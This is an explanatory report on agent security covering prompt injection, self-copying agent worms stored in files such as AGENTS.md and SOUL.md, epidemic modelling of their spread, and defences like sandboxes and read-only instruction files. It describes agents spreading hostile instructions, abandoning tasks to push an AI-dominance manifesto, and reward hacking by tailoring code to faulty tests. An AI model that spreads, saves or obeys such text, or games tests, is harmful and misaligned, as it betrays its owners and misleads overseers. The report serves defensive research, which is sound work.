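The gate nearly halved the average violation rate, which is a good result for a measure that only adds warnings. But more than half of the insider's attempts still succeeded in two of the three kinds of team. The improvement was smallest against the insider in the plan-first patrol, although the gate marked 105 of the 144 messages there as needing a local check. Many of the remaining violations probably happened because robots read the warning and acted anyway.

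A stricter gate could hold each doubtful message until a robot had checked the claim. This would make the warnings harder to ignore, but the team would have to wait. A robot can check whether an aisle is clear by driving there, but to check whether an engineer approved a braking distance, the gate would need access to a record of approvals that the maintenance agent can't edit.

### Permissions tied to the original request

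Hardy's remedy for the compiler was a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants access to it. GNU's *confused deputy* page describes the problem as a possible result of separating those two functions. With capabilities, the Tymshare customer would have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, but had no such token.

In the warehouse, the operator could similarly tie the maintenance agent's permissions to the person who made the original request and to the purpose of the job. Suppose a supplier's fault report starts a job. Ordinary software outside the language model records where the job came from. It lets the agent read robot 17's logs and draft a proposal, but not sign an update. The agent then asks a planning agent for advice, and the planning agent recommends that the whole fleet brake at one metre. Although the planning agent is trusted, its recommendation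 is part of the supplier's job, so the maintenance agent still can't sign the change.

An engineer's request would start a job with different permissions. If the engineer asked to shorten one robot model's braking distance from 3 metres to 2.5, the software would let the agent sign only that change. False claims could still confuse the language model, but they would not give it extra permissions to misuse.

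When an agent reads text from several people, such as the supplier's report and the engineer's request, its answer may depend on all of it, and nobody can reliably tell which sentence influenced the answer. A cautious rule would let the agent act on the answer only in ways that both people are permitted to act. But then a single note from the supplier in the agent's memory could stop it from doing the engineer's work. Starting each job with an empty memory would avoid this, but the agent would also forget useful lessons from earlier repairs.

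Such limits also remove some of the flexibility that makes agents useful. The attack by Triedman and colleagues worked because the coordinator looked for another approach when the first failed, and they warn that defences may block this behaviour when a user needs it. The Record reports that the proponent of one possible fix for prompt injection admitted it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

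Human approval adds delay. If a real brake fault appears at two in the morning and the engineer who can approve a new setting arrives at eight, the robots wait six hours for it. The operator could let the agent stop robots without approval, since a stopped robot is usually safer than one that brakes late, but an attacker could then halt the warehouse with a false fault report. The engineer also needs to see who first reported the fault and what evidence supports the report. If the approval screen shows only the agent's summary, the engineer can be misled in the same way as the agent.

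Automatic checks are much faster. Liang and colleagues built a prototype called T-Guard, which gives each agent a trust score and can block risky actions by agents with low scores. In a test with one software kit and GPT-4o, it added about 31 milliseconds of delay and cut the amount of work the system could handle by 8.2%. It also wrongly flagged about 36 of every 1,000 harmless inputs.

Liang and colleagues report that T-Guard blocked 94.8% of attacks, but this figure includes attacks that would have failed anyway. T-Guard cut the average success rate from 48.4% to 5.2%, so it stopped about 89% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and it added only a small delay. But a 5% chance of success per attempt is still too high for an agent that can change 200 robots, because an attacker can try again.

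In *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP*, Antipov (2026) reports similar weaknesses in the software that connects agents to tools and to one another. Antipov advises developers to treat messages from other agents as untrusted and to require separate authorization for sensitive actions.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, the NCSC advises that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk. The warehouse could still use one to diagnose faults and draft repairs, while a simpler program held the signing key and refused any braking distance outside limits the engineers had set.

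## Instructions that copy themselves from agent to agent

The self-copying instructions in Lee and Tiwari's simulated towns soon died out unless the residents' memory system kept them. Later attacks make the instructions persist by storing them in a file that the agent loads every time it starts.

### The cycle and the files that sustain it

The attack repeats four steps:

1. An agent reads hostile text in a message, web page, document or skill package.
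2. It saves the text in a file that it will load again later.
3. At the next start it reads the file and acts on the instructions.
4. It passes the text on to another agent, and the cycle begins again there.

A language model keeps no memory between sessions, so an agent that works for weeks has to store what it needs in files. OpenClaw, a popular open-source program for running personal agents, keeps several, including SOUL.md, which describes the agent's personality, and AGENTS.md, which contains its working rules. OpenClaw adds both to the model's standing instructions at the start of each session. The agent can edit these files to record how its owner likes things done, but it can also copy in text from a stranger's message, which then becomes a standing instruction.

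Text saved there survives a restart, like the note in the warehouse agent's memory. It also gains authority, because it now appears among the owner's rules and the model has no record of who wrote it.

Newer self-copying attacks have to get each agent to save and forward the text, but earlier ones did not. In *Agent Smith* (2024), researchers placed one manipulated image in the memory of one agent in a simulated population of up to a million. The agents chatted in pairs, and almost all of them soon showed the image's harmful effect, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026). *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) points out that the memory system does the copying in such attacks, because it stores incoming text and images unchanged. The worm that Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* differs from the newer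 attacks because it uses its own language model to break into machines.

### AgentWorm: 2,250 attempts to infect an agent

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of the full cycle on real agent software. The test used an unmodified version of OpenClaw, which had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. A script infected the first agent, which then tried to infect a second by sharing a link to a web page containing the hostile instructions, recommending a skill package whose set-up steps added them, or sending them directly in a message.

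The instructions also carried one of three harmful tasks: collecting information about the computer, wasting its processing power, or fetching new orders from the attacker's website. The researchers ran 50 trials of each combination of five models, three routes and three tasks, for a total of 2,250. In each trial, the infected agent could make up to three attempts of up to eight conversation turns each.

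A trial counted as a success only if it met all three of these conditions:

- **Persistence:** the hostile text was in the victim's AGENTS.md file after the conversation.
- **Execution:** after a restart, the victim carried out the harmful task, which left a file as evidence.
- **Propagation:** when the victim received a routine request in a new channel, its reply contained the hostile text.

Meeting the last condition shows that the victim would send the text to other agents, but not that the text would infect any of them. The table gives the share of trials that met all three conditions.

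| Model | Web page | Skill package | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
| All models | 51% | 82% | 55% | 63% |

GLM-5 resisted most attacks delivered through web pages and messages, but those delivered through skill packages almost always succeeded. Packages normally come with set-up steps, so following them looks like part of the agent's job. However, the researchers had installed the packages in advance, so the 82% may not reflect how often an agent would download a stranger's package from a marketplace.

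Zhang and colleagues conclude that success depended on the route and not on the harmful task. The average success rates for the three tasks are indeed fairly close, ranging from 57% to 69%. But when GLM-5 received the text by direct message, the rate was 62% for collecting information and only 16% for fetching the attacker's orders. The task seems to matter more when the model is already less likely to follow instructions that arrive by that route.

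Repeated attempts also helped the attacker. Attacks on DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded on the first attempt in 54% of trials and within three attempts in 78%. For Kimi-K2.5, the rates were 22% and 40%. An operator who tests an agent with a single hostile message will therefore overestimate its resistance.

Some infected agents spread the worm without carrying out its harmful task, so monitoring only for damage would miss them. Kimi-K2.5 saved the worm's text in 65% of trials and passed it on in 55%, but carried out the task in only 48%, because it often identified the command as dangerous when about to run it.

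Two smaller experiments tested how long the infection lasts and how far it travels. In 90 trials with five restarts each, no agent ever removed the text from its own instruction file. In another 90 trials, the worm could spread along a real chain of up to five hops, a hop being one transfer from an infected agent to a clean one. The average chain reached 4.8 hops with skill packages, 4.1 with web pages and 3.0 with direct messages. A link or package stays the same however often agents share it, but each agent rewrote the direct message in its own words. This rewording weakened the message, turning a "Coordinator directive" into a "Peer suggestion".

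Zhang and colleagues expect the worm to spread more slowly on a real network than it did in their test, because the test conditions made spreading easier. All the agents ran on one computer, and a relay program replaced the messaging apps. The channels carried no other conversation to distract the agents, and no person was there to notice one agent asking another to change its settings. The researchers also did not test any models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Their forecast for 40,000 agents also depends on how the agents are connected.

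The skill-package attack also worked on Hermes Agent, a separately developed program, after the researchers adapted it. With Minimax-M2.5, it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% on OpenClaw. Hermes scans packages before installing them and loads a package's full instructions only when the agent needs them. The scanner caught the original packages every time but none of the reworded ones.

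### Written rules, blocked commands and a sandbox

Zhang and colleagues then tried three kinds of defence on four of the models. The first was written rules in the agent's own instruction files, taken from what OpenClaw users had published. General advice to be careful with links and outside actions cut the attack success rate from 65% to 55%. Adding a rule to treat web pages and other people's messages as data lowered it only to 53%. The strictest version also forbade the agent to change its own files at the request of a message, web page or skill package. This cut the rate to 37%, but attacks through skill packages still succeeded half the time.

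The researchers found a common pattern in the failures. The hostile text had ended up in the same file as the rule against it. The model gave both the same authority and followed the hostile text, which had more specific, numbered steps.

OpenClaw also has controls that work outside the language model. An operator can limit the commands the agent may run, or run all its tools in a sandbox.

| Control | Saved the text | Did the harmful task | Passed the text on | Met all three conditions |
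|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% | 65% |
| Commands blocked | 75% | 0% | 70% | 0% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The zero in the last column for blocked commands is misleading because an attack counts as a success only if the harmful task runs. OpenClaw edits files with a separate tool that the block doesn't cover, so agents kept saving the text and passing it on almost as often as before. A harmful task that needed no commands could still have worked, and so could the original tasks if the operator later lifted the block.

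With the sandbox on, the agent works in a temporary copy of its environment. Any hostile text it adds to AGENTS.md disappears when the session ends, so the next session starts from the clean file. The sandbox does this regardless of how easily the model is fooled, provided the agent can't break out. It doesn't stop the agent from believing a hostile message during a session or encountering the same message in a later one.

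This protection inconveniences the owner, because the sandbox also discards useful changes that the agent makes to its own instructions. A maintenance agent's job is to make lasting changes on other machines, so its sandbox has to let updates out, and a harmful setting could get out the same way. But the agent can send updates without changing its own instruction files, so the operator can make those files read-only for the agent.

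Few operators seem to use the sandbox. Of the 82 OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers found on GitHub and could read, none turned it on and only 3 restricted commands. Authentication was required in 51, which keeps strangers from giving the agent direct orders but doesn't help when an authenticated user's agent opens a hostile web page. Only 14 of the files came from active deployments, and the rest were mostly templates and backups, so they don't give a reliable rate for all 40,000 installations. Inconvenience may partly explain why so few files had these restrictions. One operator reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and went back to a looser setting.

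### Mind viruses in teams and chains

Papadopoulos and colleagues asked whether an idea could spread among agents purely by persuasion. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that, once adopted by an agent, makes that agent pass it on. To create one, they had a language model write candidate texts, measured how well each spread, and had the model rewrite the best ones over several generations.

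The first experiment used teams of six agents with a shared programming project. One agent started with the mind virus in its instructions and could only send messages. At the end, the researchers told the others that their memory was about to be erased and let them write down what was important to them. An agent counted as infected if its notes clearly argued for the idea.

Harmless ideas, such as a concern for whales, spread more easily than harmful ones. A text calling for AI systems to dominate humans infected teams running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen 3.5 model, but not teams running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Infected Gemini agents stopped working on the project, wrote programs to copy their manifesto into other files, and talked about "purging" teammates that did not join. Truly dangerous actions were rare, but in one of 20 trials an agent sent commands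 to the internal service of the cloud it was running on.

The viruses spread poorly when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to infect the other four. A maintenance agent that takes messages from only one or two others would be partly protected in the same way.

The second experiment was a chain in which an infected agent talked with a clean one for ten turns each. The researchers then erased the conversation, kept only the agents' files, and paired each newly infected agent with another clean one. Some ideas lasted for ten hops but changed along the way. For example, a text about AI supremacy gradually merged with OpenClaw's default advice to be resourceful and helpful. The texts that survived best included an instruction to copy them word for word.

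The researchers also evolved texts that made agents take specific actions. Four spread among both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agents. These texts made agents advertise an invented cryptocurrency, secretly alter a programming tool, delete files from a user's home folder, or run an installation program from an unknown source. A fifth, meant to steal secrets, never spread among the Haiku agents.

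The text spread much more often when agents saved it in SOUL.md. Those agents infected their next partner in 55% of attempts, compared with 17% for agents that saved it in another file. Agents that used another file failed to pass the idea on at all in 68% of attempts, often because they overlooked or dismissed the file when they woke up.

More capable models were often more resistant, but not always. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the text even when it was already in its own SOUL.md. It deleted the text and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, but GPT-5.4 was about as easy to infect as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The agent's situation mattered too:

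- Agents with an empty SOUL.md and nothing to do were the easiest to infect.
- Agents with a programming task often became absorbed in it and forgot to pass the idea on.
- Agents that believed they were on a social network trusted messages less.

When the researchers extended the chains to 20 hops, copying errors occasionally produced versions of the virus that infected new agents more often than the original. One of these versions credited the text to a particular agent, which made it look more legitimate.

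The most effective defence was a short warning at the end of SOUL.md that some agents carry self-spreading ideas, and that a request to do something and pass it on is a sign of one. Infection fell almost to zero, and some warned agents persuaded their infected partners to remove the text. The researchers then tried to evolve texts that would get past the warning, but none of the more than 150 they tested over 15 generations spread beyond the first hop.

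### Little sign of spread on Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network for AI agents where people have tried to spread instructions. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) cites a count of 506 posts in 72 hours that contained prompt injections aimed at AI readers. The count does not measure whether agents then passed those instructions on to each other.

Papadopoulos and colleagues searched 1.4 million Moltbook posts dated up to 18 March 2026. After removing a large spam campaign, they used keywords and a language model to find about 400 accounts that had tried to spread something like a mind virus, in about 2,000 posts. They then looked for later posts that repeated the same links or wording.

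Nearly all the apparent outbreaks came from one account or a few. In the clearest case, seven accounts posted at the same regular intervals and asked every reader to repeat their invitation. A few other agents did so, but their posts stopped when the seven accounts stopped. A mock religion called Crustafarianism drew more independent activity, though it was also popular with people, who may have told their agents about it. The researchers found no evidence of highly successful spread between agents. They searched public posts for fairly explicit wording, so they could have missed subtler texts or infections passed on in private.

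Spreading a virus through posts was also hard in the laboratory. The researchers built a copy of Moltbook and evolved texts for it, but none infected a second agent. The first agent, influenced by the other posts it had read, weakened the message when it wrote its own post. The researchers had more success when they combined the text with ordinary malware, an installation program that overwrote SOUL.md directly. This hybrid spread one hop in about 60% of attempts with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% with GPT-5.4.

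### Why a warning worked in one study and failed in the other

A paragraph of advice almost eliminated infection in the Mind Viruses chains, but AgentWorm still succeeded 37% of the time against stricter-sounding rules. These results are compatible because the advice, attacks and models all differed.

Agents in Mind Viruses were warned to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on, which a self-spreading text can hardly avoid containing. When the researchers evolved a text with subtler wording to get around the warning, it survived one hop only about 5% of the time. The OpenClaw rules instead described which sources to distrust and which files to protect. An agent following them had to work out that a set-up step in a skill package was a hostile instruction from an untrusted source.

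The attack's route explains only part of the gap. The warning was tested just on messages from another agent, while half of AgentWorm's skill packages got past the strictest rules. But 35% of AgentWorm's direct messages got past those rules too.

The position of the hostile text probably mattered as well. In the Mind Viruses chains, a warned agent received the text in a message, with the warning already in its instructions, and had to decide whether to save it. In the typical AgentWorm failure, the text was already in the instruction file, where it had the same standing as the rule. A model can reject hostile text even there, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did, but the models in the AgentWorm tests often did not.

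The two tests also used different models. Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to defeat the warning only on Claude Haiku 4.5, which refused openly harmful ideologies even without the warning. Zhang and colleagues tested the written rules on Minimax-M2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5 and Kimi-K2.5, and let the attacker start again twice after a failure. Both studies included DeepSeek-V3.2, but Papadopoulos and colleagues did not try to defeat the warning on it.

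Neither study tested the Mind Viruses warning in OpenClaw against AgentWorm's skill packages. Papadopoulos and colleagues accept that a text combined with a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safety training, might defeat the warning. Researchers lack a common test for settling such questions. In a survey of 116 papers, up to April 2026, Chu found no benchmark that covered attacks persisting from one session to the next.

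Adding the warning takes almost no effort, so an operator has little reason to leave it out. Relying on it would be unwise for an agent that holds a signing key, because the warning works only if the model detects the attack. A sandbox or a read-only instruction file protects the next session even if the model doesn't detect it.

### A worm that crosses from one platform to another

Companies often run agents built on different software, and a worm designed for one platform might fail on another. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (Zha and Wang, May 2026) reports a worm that passed through three agents in a row across different platforms without being adapted to each one. The agents only needed to share a messaging channel. The researchers withheld the platforms' names while the developers worked on fixes.

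The worm spread through scheduled tasks. Many agents run at regular intervals, read a file of pending jobs and post a message if something needs attention. Once hostile text was in that file, the agent read it on its next run and posted it in the shared channel, where other agents read it. Nobody had to click or reply to anything after the first message. The worm also reached agents with more privileges, because an agent with few privileges could pass the text to one that was allowed to run programs.

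Zha and Wang wrote a program that searches a platform's source code for files an attacker could use in this way. It found 31 across the three platforms. Five went into the model's standing instructions, and 26 went into the part of the input where a user's requests normally appear. The model was more likely to follow text from the second group. Mind Viruses found that SOUL.md, part of the standing instructions, was the best place for hostile text. The two results don't conflict, because Mind Viruses compared a file that loads automatically with files that the agent has to open. Automatic loading helps the attacker in both parts of the input, and a job list may be even more useful than a personality file because the model treats it as a current task.

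Most of these results are descriptive. Both models tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time. However, the paper doesn't give the number of trials, and both models were already old. The study shows that a worm can cross platforms but doesn't establish how often it would succeed.

Removing individual permissions gave only partial protection. An agent without permission to send messages became infected but could not infect others. An agent without permission to write files passed the text on but did not keep it. Removing both permissions stopped the worm but also prevented much of the agent's normal work.

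Zha and Wang therefore designed a defence that controls the order of events. Their argument is that hostile text does lasting damage only if an agent writes it to a file, later reads that file back into the model, and then takes a risky action. The program that runs the agent breaks this sequence in four places:

- It locks the main instruction files, so that only an administrator can change them.
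- It labels every file that contains outside text, and refuses to load a labelled file into the model while the agent can still take risky actions.
- It holds the agent's new notes in a separate store, and admits only short entries in a fixed format to the memory that loads automatically.
- After the agent has read outside material, it blocks risky actions or asks for approval.

The researchers prove that no worm can complete the sequence under this defence. The proof assumes that the controlling program sees every such read and every risky action, that labels survive restarts and renaming, that the system starts clean, and that the language model can never remove a label itself. If the program missed even one way of loading a file, the first assumption would fail.

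In tests on one of the three platforms, the defence blocked every attack the researchers had demonstrated. They report that normal work continued, but give no figures for delays or wrongly blocked actions. The defence could considerably disrupt the work of the warehouse's maintenance agent, which reads suppliers' fault reports all day. After each report, the agent would need approval to sign an update, much as it would if its permissions depended on who had started the job.

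### Infection through shared documents

Agents can infect one another without exchanging messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes simulated offices and households in which each person has a private assistant and people share ordinary documents. An assistant reads a poisoned report, saves the hostile instructions in its memory, and later copies them into an unrelated document for somebody else. That person's assistant reads the document and does the same.

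The attack avoids the loss of meaning that weakened AgentWorm's direct messages and many of the mind viruses. The instructions tell each infected assistant to send every new document through a service that the attacker runs, and the service inserts a fresh copy of the instructions. The assistant needs to retain only the goal and the instruction to use the service.

From one poisoned document, the attacker's goal spread to the memory of 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% with Kimi-K2.6, 85% with GPT-OSS-120B and 98% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These averages come from 36 simulated settings with 3 to 12 assistants each. The goals ranged from a harmless preference for a soft drink to repeatedly running the attacker's software.

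Better resistance made the attack harder to develop but did not prevent it. The researchers needed 4,002 test runs to find a text that spread among the GPT-5.6 Luna assistants. They stopped testing Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost, but their search against Luna had also looked unpromising at that stage. By comparison, the 150 texts that failed against the Mind Viruses warning are a small number.

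Cross (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* that, in OpenAI's own tests, an internal system produced prompt injections that agents copied into their own emails and files. The system, GPT-Red, attacks the company's models to find weaknesses. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models to resist such injections.

Erasing an infected assistant's memory doesn't end the outbreak, because the poisoned documents are still in circulation and can infect it again. In a larger simulation, one document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps. An operator can block the attacker's service by letting assistants send files only to approved addresses, although a weaker version of the attack works without the service. An operator can also check each note before the assistant saves it. An ordinary text classifier that checked whether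 an instruction seemed to come from someone other than the user caught every infected memory produced by the main attack and wrongly flagged 4 of 24 harmless ones. OpenClaw, which the researchers used for all the assistants, neither restricts addresses nor checks notes by default.

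## How network structure determines the size of the damage

An attacker who controls the warehouse's maintenance agent can corrupt all 200 robots with one update. If the attacker controls only a single robot, that robot infects some of its five neighbours, they infect some of theirs, and the infection takes several rounds to cross the building. Even if the harmful setting is the same in both attacks, staff have much more time to stop the slower one, and it may die out by itself.

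### One step from the centre, or many between neighbours

The maintenance agent and its robots form a star, a network in which one central member is linked to all the others. The robots' messages to their neighbours form a peer network, which has no centre.

In a star network, a compromised agent at the centre can send the corrupted update directly to every robot, so no robot has to infect another. The number of robots compromised is the total number of robots multiplied by the fraction that accept the update. In a network of 200 robots, the attacker gets all 200 if every robot accepts it and 20 if only one in ten does.

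An infection that passes between neighbours grows if each infected robot infects more than one other, on average, before the staff restore it. Below that rate, each generation of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. This tipping point is called the epidemic threshold.

*Got the Flu (or Mumps)?* (2010) shows that, in the standard models, a network affects this threshold only through the largest eigenvalue of its table of links. The higher this eigenvalue, the more easily an infection spreads. It is 5 in a peer network where everyone has five two-way links, and about 14 (the square root of 200) in a star with 200 outer members and two-way links. However, Azizan Ruhi, Thrampoulidis and Hassibi note in *Improved Bounds on the Epidemic Threshold of Exact SIS Models* (2016) that the usual threshold isn't exact for stars.

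If the centre can infect the robots but they can't infect it or one another, the number is zero. The theory then predicts that every infection dies out, and the infection indeed doesn't return once staff have cleaned the maintenance agent and the robots. But the number doesn't measure the damage done before then. The centre can infect all 200 robots in one step, and all of them may brake late before staff clean them.

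Restoring the robots alone doesn't help much either, because the maintenance agent keeps sending corrupted updates. If only one healthy robot in ten accepts each corrupted update and the staff restore half of the corrupted robots between updates, the number of corrupted robots still settles at about 36 after each update.

A star-shaped network protects its members from one another. *BlindGuard* (2025) tested a defence for teams of language-model agents, including a star-shaped team in which an outer agent launched the attack. The defence wrongly flagged the central agent, but the attack still stopped because it could not spread beyond the centre and the outer agents had no links to each other.

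### The susceptible-infected-susceptible model

The susceptible-infected-susceptible (SIS) model is the usual way to estimate how far a peer-to-peer infection spreads. *Structural Analysis of Viral Spreading Processes in Social and Communication Networks* (2012) describes each member as either susceptible, meaning it can catch the infection, or infected, meaning it can pass it on. A member that recovers becomes susceptible again, like a robot whose staff restore its old software without fixing the vulnerability.

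Zhang and colleagues used this model to project how AgentWorm might spread among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. The projection has three inputs: the number of contacts each agent has per round (k), the attack success rate (s), and the share of infected agents cleaned up per round (c). They took the success rate from their trials and assumed the other two values.

With five contacts and a 63% success rate, an infected agent infects 3.15 others in a round, so one case becomes 4.15. The model runs in continuous time, so it uses the growth rate b that multiplies the cases by 4.15 in one round:

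b = ln(1 + k × s)

Cleaning up a share c of the cases leaves 1 − c of them. The matching recovery rate is

g = −ln(1 − c)

As the infection spreads, more of its contacts are with agents that already have it. If a share i of the agents is infected, new cases appear at a rate of b × i × (1 − i) and old ones disappear at a rate of g × i. The two rates are equal when 1 − i = g/b, so the lasting infected share is

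1 − g/b

This holds if b is greater than g. Otherwise cleanup outpaces growth and the infection dies out.

With five contacts per round (k = 5) and a 63% success rate (s = 63%), b is 1.42. At 5% cleanup, g is 0.05 and the lasting share is 96%. At 50% cleanup, g is 0.69 and the lasting share is 51%. With one contact per round, b falls to 0.49, which is less than 0.69, so 50% cleanup ends the outbreak. The table applies the formulas to other numbers of contacts at the same success rate.

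| Contacts per round | Lasting share at 5% cleanup | Lasting share at 50% cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | Dies out |
| 2 | 94% | 15% |
| 5 | 96% | 51% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% |

Cutting contacts achieves little when cleanup is slow. With a 5% chance of cleanup per round, an agent stays infected for 20 rounds on average and has many chances to infect others. Using a more resistant model doesn't help much either. With five contacts, replacing the most easily infected model in the trials (84%) with the most resistant (40%) lowers the lasting share of infected agents only from 97% to 95%. With a 50% chance of cleanup, the same change lowers it from 58% to 37%.

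Zhang and colleagues' formulas imply that cleaning up 76% of infected agents per round would end the outbreak even with five contacts. This doesn't quite support their conclusion that frequent cleanup alone can't prevent a large outbreak. The model doesn't specify how long a round lasts. A security team might manage that rate if a round took a day, but not if it took a minute.

In a fleet of 200 robots with five contacts and 5% cleanup, an infection that starts with one robot would reach about half its final size in just under four rounds.

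### Why real outbreaks may be smaller

These figures are projections. Nobody has released AgentWorm among 40,000 agents, and the longest chain in the trials had five hops. Two of the model's simplifications probably make the projected outbreak too large.

The first assumption is even mixing, which means that an infected agent is equally likely to meet any other. Robots in an aisle mostly meet the robots beside them, which share many of the same neighbours. If stationary robots form a triangular grid, each with six neighbours, and every contact causes an infection, then the infection reaches at most 1 + 3r(r + 1) robots after r rounds. The total is 7 after one round, 19 after two and 37 after three, and it takes eight rounds to reach 200. If each infected robot instead infected six healthy ones in every round, the total would be 7, then 49, then more than 200 in the third round. Real warehouse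 robots move around, so they would fall somewhere in between.

In the model, every attempt also has the same chance of success. A 63% average could mean that attempts succeed 63% of the time against every agent, or that they always succeed against 63% of agents and never against the rest. In the second case, the infected share could never exceed 63%, however many contacts there were. The success rate can also fall as a message passes from agent to agent. Papadopoulos and colleagues give a rule of thumb that an infection with probability p of spreading to each contact needs more than 1/p contacts per infected agent to keep growing. An infected agent would need two contacts at 63%, and six at 17%, the rate for agents that had saved a mind virus outside SOUL.md.

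Even the "lasting" share isn't permanent. *Exact Markovian SIR and SIS epidemics on networks* (2014) points out that the infection eventually disappears from any finite network, because sooner or later every member happens to be healthy at once. With half of 200 robots infected, though, that would take too long to wait for.

The model can also underestimate the damage in uneven networks. If an infected robot can infect the maintenance agent, an outbreak spreading slowly between neighbours can reach the whole fleet through a corrupted update.

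### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Bad behaviour can spread between neighbouring agents even when nobody is attacking. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The agents were told not to tailor code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. Some cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. A maintenance agent might similarly adjust a robot to pass a brake test without making it brake any better.

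Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents running GPT-5.6 Luna. Each agent could see the code six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. One planted agent always cheated and 64 planted agents were always honest. Among the rest, 44% of agents with at least one cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later.

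The planted cheater didn't cause all of this. The 11% who cheated in the first round amount to about 21 agents per network, and the planted cheater had only six neighbours. Vaid notes that some agents cheated before any neighbour had. But seeing another agent's cheat also had a strong effect in a separate experiment that controlled what the agents saw. Adding one teammate's cheat, marked as accepted, to the shared record raised cheating from 44% to 96%.

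The layout of the network may have mattered too. Cheating reached 34% of agents in networks with randomly placed links and 26% in networks where linked agents had neighbours in common. The difference is in the direction expected from the grid example, but the study was too small to establish a difference of that size.

Catching a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw them cheated. Warnings worked better, and when the honest agents told the others about the faulty test, cheating in the 256-agent networks reached 12% instead of 30%.

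The outbreak did not carry over to the networks' second problem, on which none of the 3,055 agents cheated. In the smaller tests, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times and never copied an accepted cheat.

An agent in these networks could be infected by reading a neighbour's work, even if the neighbour sent it no orders. An operator mapping the possible routes of an infection should therefore include shared records. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) makes a similar point about shared memory, which affects how fast a compromise travels and makes it harder to undo.

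### What fewer links would cost

An operator could slow all these kinds of spread by removing links, but agents also use links to correct one another's mistakes. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) combines the two effects in one calculation. If each agent is right 65% of the time and their errors are independent, an agent needs to hear from 16 neighbours for the majority to be right 90% of the time.

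Those 16 links can also carry errors. In the paper's example, a mistaken agent sends its claim over each link an average of 0.12 times before somebody corrects it. If a third of receivers believe the claim, each mistaken agent misleads an average of 16 × 0.12 × 1/3 = 0.64 others and the error dies out. If two thirds believe it, each misleads 1.28 others and the error spreads. No network of agents that believe false claims this often could be both accurate enough and safe.

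If each agent can send only a fixed number of messages, adding links divides those messages among more recipients and does not change the threshold. This limit doesn't apply to corrupted updates, because one published file can serve 200 robots as easily as 20.

Niu and colleagues also tested six agents running Grok 4.3, one of which started with a false claim. When each agent had two links, that agent misled 0.67 neighbours on average, rising to 1.33 with four links and 1.67 with five. A third of the neighbours believed the claim each time, so the increase came entirely from the larger number of neighbours. However, the agents saw a reliability score for each source and followed it exactly in all 420 decisions. The test therefore confirms the arithmetic but doesn't measure how often such agents normally accept false claims.

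### Ten maintenance agents instead of one

An operator can keep the efficiency of a star network and limit the damage by dividing the fleet into segments, each with its own maintainer. Suppose ten maintenance agents serve 20 robots each, and robots accept updates only from their own maintainer and can't infect robots in other segments. An attacker has a 1% chance of breaching each maintenance agent in a year.

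If ten maintenance agents each serve 20 robots, and each agent has a 1% chance of being compromised, the expected loss is 10 × 1% × 20, or two robots. A single agent serving all 200 robots with the same 1% chance gives the same expected loss, 1% × 200. Segmentation doesn't change this average, but it makes losses smaller and more frequent.

| | One agent for 200 robots | Ten agents that fail independently | Ten agents with one shared flaw |
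|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one breach | 1% | 9.6% | 1% |
| Expected loss | 2 robots | 2 robots | 2 robots |
| Chance of losing more than 20 robots | 1% | 0.4% | 1% |
| Chance of losing all 200 | 1% | Practically zero | 1% |

With independent maintainers, a breach is nearly ten times as likely, but each one reaches at most 20 robots. This is usually a good trade, because a warehouse can still operate slowly with 180 working robots but has to close with none. Staff can also learn of the problem from the first breach and pause updates in the other nine segments.

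The last column shows how easily the benefit disappears. One attack may compromise ten agents if they all use the same signing key, skill package or language model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) suggests checking whether agents share a base model, similar training data or nearly identical instructions.

The boundaries also have to exist on the real network. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) examined public software that runs many agents side by side on separate tasks. One program, mini-SWE-agent, put each agent in its own container, a closed-off software environment, but connected the containers to the same network by default. The researchers could pass information from one container to another. They could not do so in the same kind of test with Harbor, which gives each project a separate network.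 The researchers supplied the address themselves, so they showed that a path existed but not that an agent would find it.

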